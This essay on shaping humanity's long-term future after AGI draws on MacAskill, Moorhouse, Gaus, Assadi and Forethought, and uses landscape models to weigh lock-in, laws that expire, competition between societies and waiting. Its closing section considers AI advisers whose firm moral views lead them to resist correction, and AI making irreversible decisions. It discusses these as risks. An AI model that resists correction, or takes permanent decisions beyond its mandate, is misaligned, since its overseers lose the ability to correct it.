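Permanence matters more if most lasting arrangements fall well short of the best, as MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, the introduction to the series. He separates surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (how good the future is if we survive). Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 per cent and the future would then be 10 per cent as good as it could be, figures he calls close to his own views. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill concedes that flourishing is probably harder to influence, so he puts the two aims only "in the same ballpark of priority".

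The low figure for flourishing comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50 per cent. They describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth. Even this future could miss most of the value that was possible. Its people might give digital minds too few rights, or so many that they outvoted everyone else. They might let whoever arrived first keep other star systems, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

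They support this with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so one low factor makes the whole product low. With five factors, the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, but the average is 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score less than 0.034.

The product model makes the target narrow, but it doesn't make the landscape rugged. Raising any factor raises the product, so there is only one peak. A society that "just went up" would reach it, as long as it could improve each factor without damaging another. Simmons's case for mapping the summit in advance depends on local peaks, which this model lacks. So even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that near-best futures are rare, it doesn't follow that we should give up nearby improvements to reach one.

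Kauffman's model implies nearly the opposite. It has many local peaks, but its heights are averages, so one terrible feature can't ruin a society. If contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average world scores 50 and no world can score more than 100, so an average world has at least half the value of the best and counts as mostly great.

Neither model is evidence about real futures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call theirs a toy. Comparing the two models shows that MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion depends on how different goods combine. Someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a lack of freedom will count more possible futures as excellent than someone who thinks a life without freedom is worth almost nothing. If real societies resemble large NK landscapes, where excellent worlds are a tiny share of the total but numerous and far apart, a search should keep several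 routes open instead of looking for a single cluster.

### Whose heights?

We need more than a ranking to say that one future is half as good as another, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define such comparisons. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the best future or near-term extinction would be better than the other future for certain.

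Gaus would ask whose judgment settles that. In his 2018 essay, he counts six elements in a moral perspective. If each element has ten reasonable versions, and every combination is reasonable, there are a million reasonable perspectives. Even if everybody agreed on one element, the standards, there would still be 100,000. He refuses to treat the heights any one perspective assigns as the correct ones.

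MacAskill writes as if there were a correct moral view, but he says that people who deny this can read "correct" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This lets everyone talk sensibly about better and worse futures, but it leaves open whose preferences count when people still disagree after reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* gives good reasons to expect such disagreement. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but many people may not want to act on what their more reflective selves would think. Even two people who both ended up wanting to maximize happiness might still disagree about which experiences are happiest.

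MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Gaus's objection to separate moral communities applies here on a vast scale, because groups in different galaxies could learn very little from each other. The bargain also depends on each group's ideal at the time of the trade, so a group that later changed its mind might have traded away what it now wanted.

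So the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. MacAskill uses a ranking to decide what is worth working on, and Gaus wants to know which rules people with different rankings can share. The conflict becomes serious when one ranking directs something everybody has to live under, such as an AGI that enforces a world constitution. As the Niskanen Center explains, Gaus thought a society selects its rules through continuing interaction, not in a single moment of collective choice. An AGI constitution would come close to such a moment. Gaus also thought that only a society with many competing perspectives has a reasonable hope of understanding perfect justice, and that such a society could never devote itself to one ideal. If he was right, a civilization that gave its AGI a single ideal would lose the disagreement that could have corrected that ideal.

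Gaus also objected to this kind of calculation because he saw the pursuit of an ideal as an exercise in Knightian uncertainty, in which we can't attach useful probabilities to the outcomes. On that view, a claim that the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be is a guess, however carefully someone reasons towards it. Even if we refuse to guess, somebody will still have to decide whether to allow permanent commitments, and the case for caution is strongest if nobody can estimate the results.

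MacAskill agrees, saying that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be "a great mistake". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. This state resembles Gaus's Open Society, except that it is still a stage on the way to a destination.

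### Rules that expire

*How to Make the Future Better* turns this caution into proposals for keeping options open. They include preventing dictatorship after AGI, delaying decisions about who owns resources in space, and slowing the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. MacAskill would also have major new laws and institutions expire unless people voted to renew them.

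The idea dates back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". More recently, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

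An expiry date gives a society a regular chance to walk downhill from a peak, because supporters of the current arrangement need a majority to keep it, instead of reformers needing a majority to end it. This is an inference from the models, and it fits Barrett's case for institutions that make later improvement easier.

How long a law should last depends on how fast the landscape changes. If 2 per cent of the entries in the table change each year, the landscape after 20 years has a correlation of 0.67 with the original. If it changes ten times faster, the correlation after 20 years is 0.02, and a law would have to expire after two years to face as much change as a 20-year law at the slower rate. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years, so that it would automatically expire sooner as AI sped up.

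Expiry dates can end good rules as well as bad ones. A law that needs renewal every 20 years, with a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, which is too low for a ban on slavery. Temporary rules therefore make most sense where people know little. MacAskill's examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI.

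An expiry date also can't restrain a government that has reached escape velocity, because the government will renew itself. The date matters only if the AI systems that run the army and police stop obeying when the term ends. In principle, a society could design its AGI to enforce one permanent rule, that all other rules expire. This would lock in the ability to change course and very little else. It would still bind later generations, who might reasonably want to make some rights permanent.

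### Climbing the wrong landscape

The danger discussed so far is that somebody steers civilization to a poor place and fixes it there. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI considers the possibility that nobody steers. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

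Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome. Digital minds could repeat the pattern much faster, because they could copy themselves and change to suit their work. Assadi mentions an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete economically.

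In the models' terms, the same set of social worlds has two landscapes, one where height is how good a society is and one where height is how well it survives and spreads. Gaus's explorers climb the first when they copy arrangements they judge to be better, while competition drives everyone up the second. Assadi points out that the two must be somewhat related, because the world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolution, but he sees no reason to expect a perfect match.

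Suppose 99 per cent of people live in a way that scores 80, and their numbers grow by 1 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent live in a way that scores 40, and their numbers grow by 3 per cent a year. Nobody switches between the two. The groups are equal in size after about 234 years, and after 500 years more than 99 per cent of people live in the way that scores 40. The average score has fallen from 79.6 to 40.2 only because the second group grew faster. If AGI made everything happen ten times faster, the same change would take 50 years.

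This weakens the argument that open exploration is the safest response to ignorance. Exploration is safe only if what spreads is roughly what people would approve of. Assadi accepts that competition looks weak now, since many countries restrict nuclear power even though cheaper and cleaner energy would probably make them more competitive. But he thinks competition may be weak because of unusual wealth and rapid change, and that it could strengthen if growth eventually reaches its limits.

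Assadi finds three conditions that could let humanity choose its future anyway: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance that they are all absent. That is the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong cooperation given no world government, times the chance of no great defensive advantage given neither of the others. Assadi gives no numbers, but if each chance were 70 per cent, the minimum would be about 34 per cent. Getting the minimum below 1 per cent would require about 20 per cent for each.

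All three remedies bring back the danger of lock-in. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state could be unusually stable because its people would have no outside society to compare it with. Easy defence might allow many different societies to survive, as distance once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands from farmers. It would also make the first division of territory permanent, including territory in outer space.

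Cooperation avoids some of this if countries can trust each other's machines. MacAskill thinks that better ways to read what goes on inside AI systems could let countries check that military AI would obey a treaty. Assadi is less confident that technology will favour honesty. In a 2015 contest based on a nuclear inspection, programmers wrote code that looked harmless to expert judges but would have let a country take credit for dismantling fake weapons. Treaties that rely on AGI would face the same problem with far more complicated software.

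### The dangers of staying open

Running more experiments gives a society more chances to find a good arrangement and more chances to cause a disaster. If 200 countries each run one experiment a year, and each experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years is 63 per cent. The NK model leaves out this risk, because every world in it can be escaped and a failed trial harms only the society that made it. Assadi acknowledges that a world government could reduce risks of the kind Bostrom described in 2019, when he argued that some future technology might let a few people devastate civilization. Experiments that could cause such a catastrophe, such as those with engineered viruses, therefore need limits that are unnecessary for experiments with school timetables.

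Waiting also has drawbacks. People who die while society reflects can't benefit from what it learns, and someone else may eliminate the options that society is trying to keep open. Forethought asks whether to accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance sooner, or to slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

Suppose a civilization could settle permanently at 60 today, or spend 50 years learning and then settle at 80. In each of those years there is a probability *x* that somebody imposes a permanent arrangement that scores 10. If the future is very long, the 50 years hardly count in themselves, and waiting is better only if

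80(1 − *x*)⁵⁰ + 10[1 − (1 − *x*)⁵⁰] > 60,

which requires *x* to be below about 0.67 per cent. If ten years of learning were enough, society could accept a risk of 3.3 per cent a year. The model therefore supports keeping options open only while the open period is fairly safe and people really do learn during it. A long pause in a dangerous world could be worse than settling for something decent.

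Countries may also find it hard to wait. If the United States slowed its AI development, China might speed up to overtake it. MacAskill answers that cooperation could last because neither government would want the upheaval of an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably detect cheating. In October 2026, Forethought argued in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States could slow its most advanced AI without losing its lead, because that lead rests on having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than on a few months' head start.

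None of this is a reason to put off goals that are urgent and well understood. Governments with opposed ideals, including the United States and the Soviet Union, helped the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox. They had good evidence that vaccination worked and didn't need to agree on a perfect society. In the break-even calculation, pursuing distant ideals was not worthwhile because success was uncertain and the losses came before any benefit. By the same calculation, action is worthwhile where success is likely and the benefit is large, even when the result is permanent.

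### Letting AI decide

A civilization with AGI also has to decide how much of the steering to leave to it. Assadi thinks people might give AGI the most important decisions as well as most of the useful work. Judging by the landscape model, how much to hand over should depend on what people can still change. If AI searches for routes and even carries out the reforms, people can still change the weights and undo them. If AI also sets the weights, it decides which peak is highest, and if people can't reverse its decisions, a mistake in the weights becomes permanent. An AI system that ran a whole economy under annual review might therefore be less dangerous than one that made a single irreversible decision about who owns the stars.

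Leaving AI out has risks as well. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, and would like officials to have AI advisers that push back when asked to serve narrow interests. He distinguishes this from corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people in charge. The two aims can conflict, because an adviser with firm moral views may resist correction, which is a serious problem if its views are wrong. A perfectly corrigible adviser leaves it possible to change course, but only for whoever controls it, and that might be a dictator. To guard against this, MacAskill wants AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, several suppliers for military AI, and oversight by more than one branch of government.
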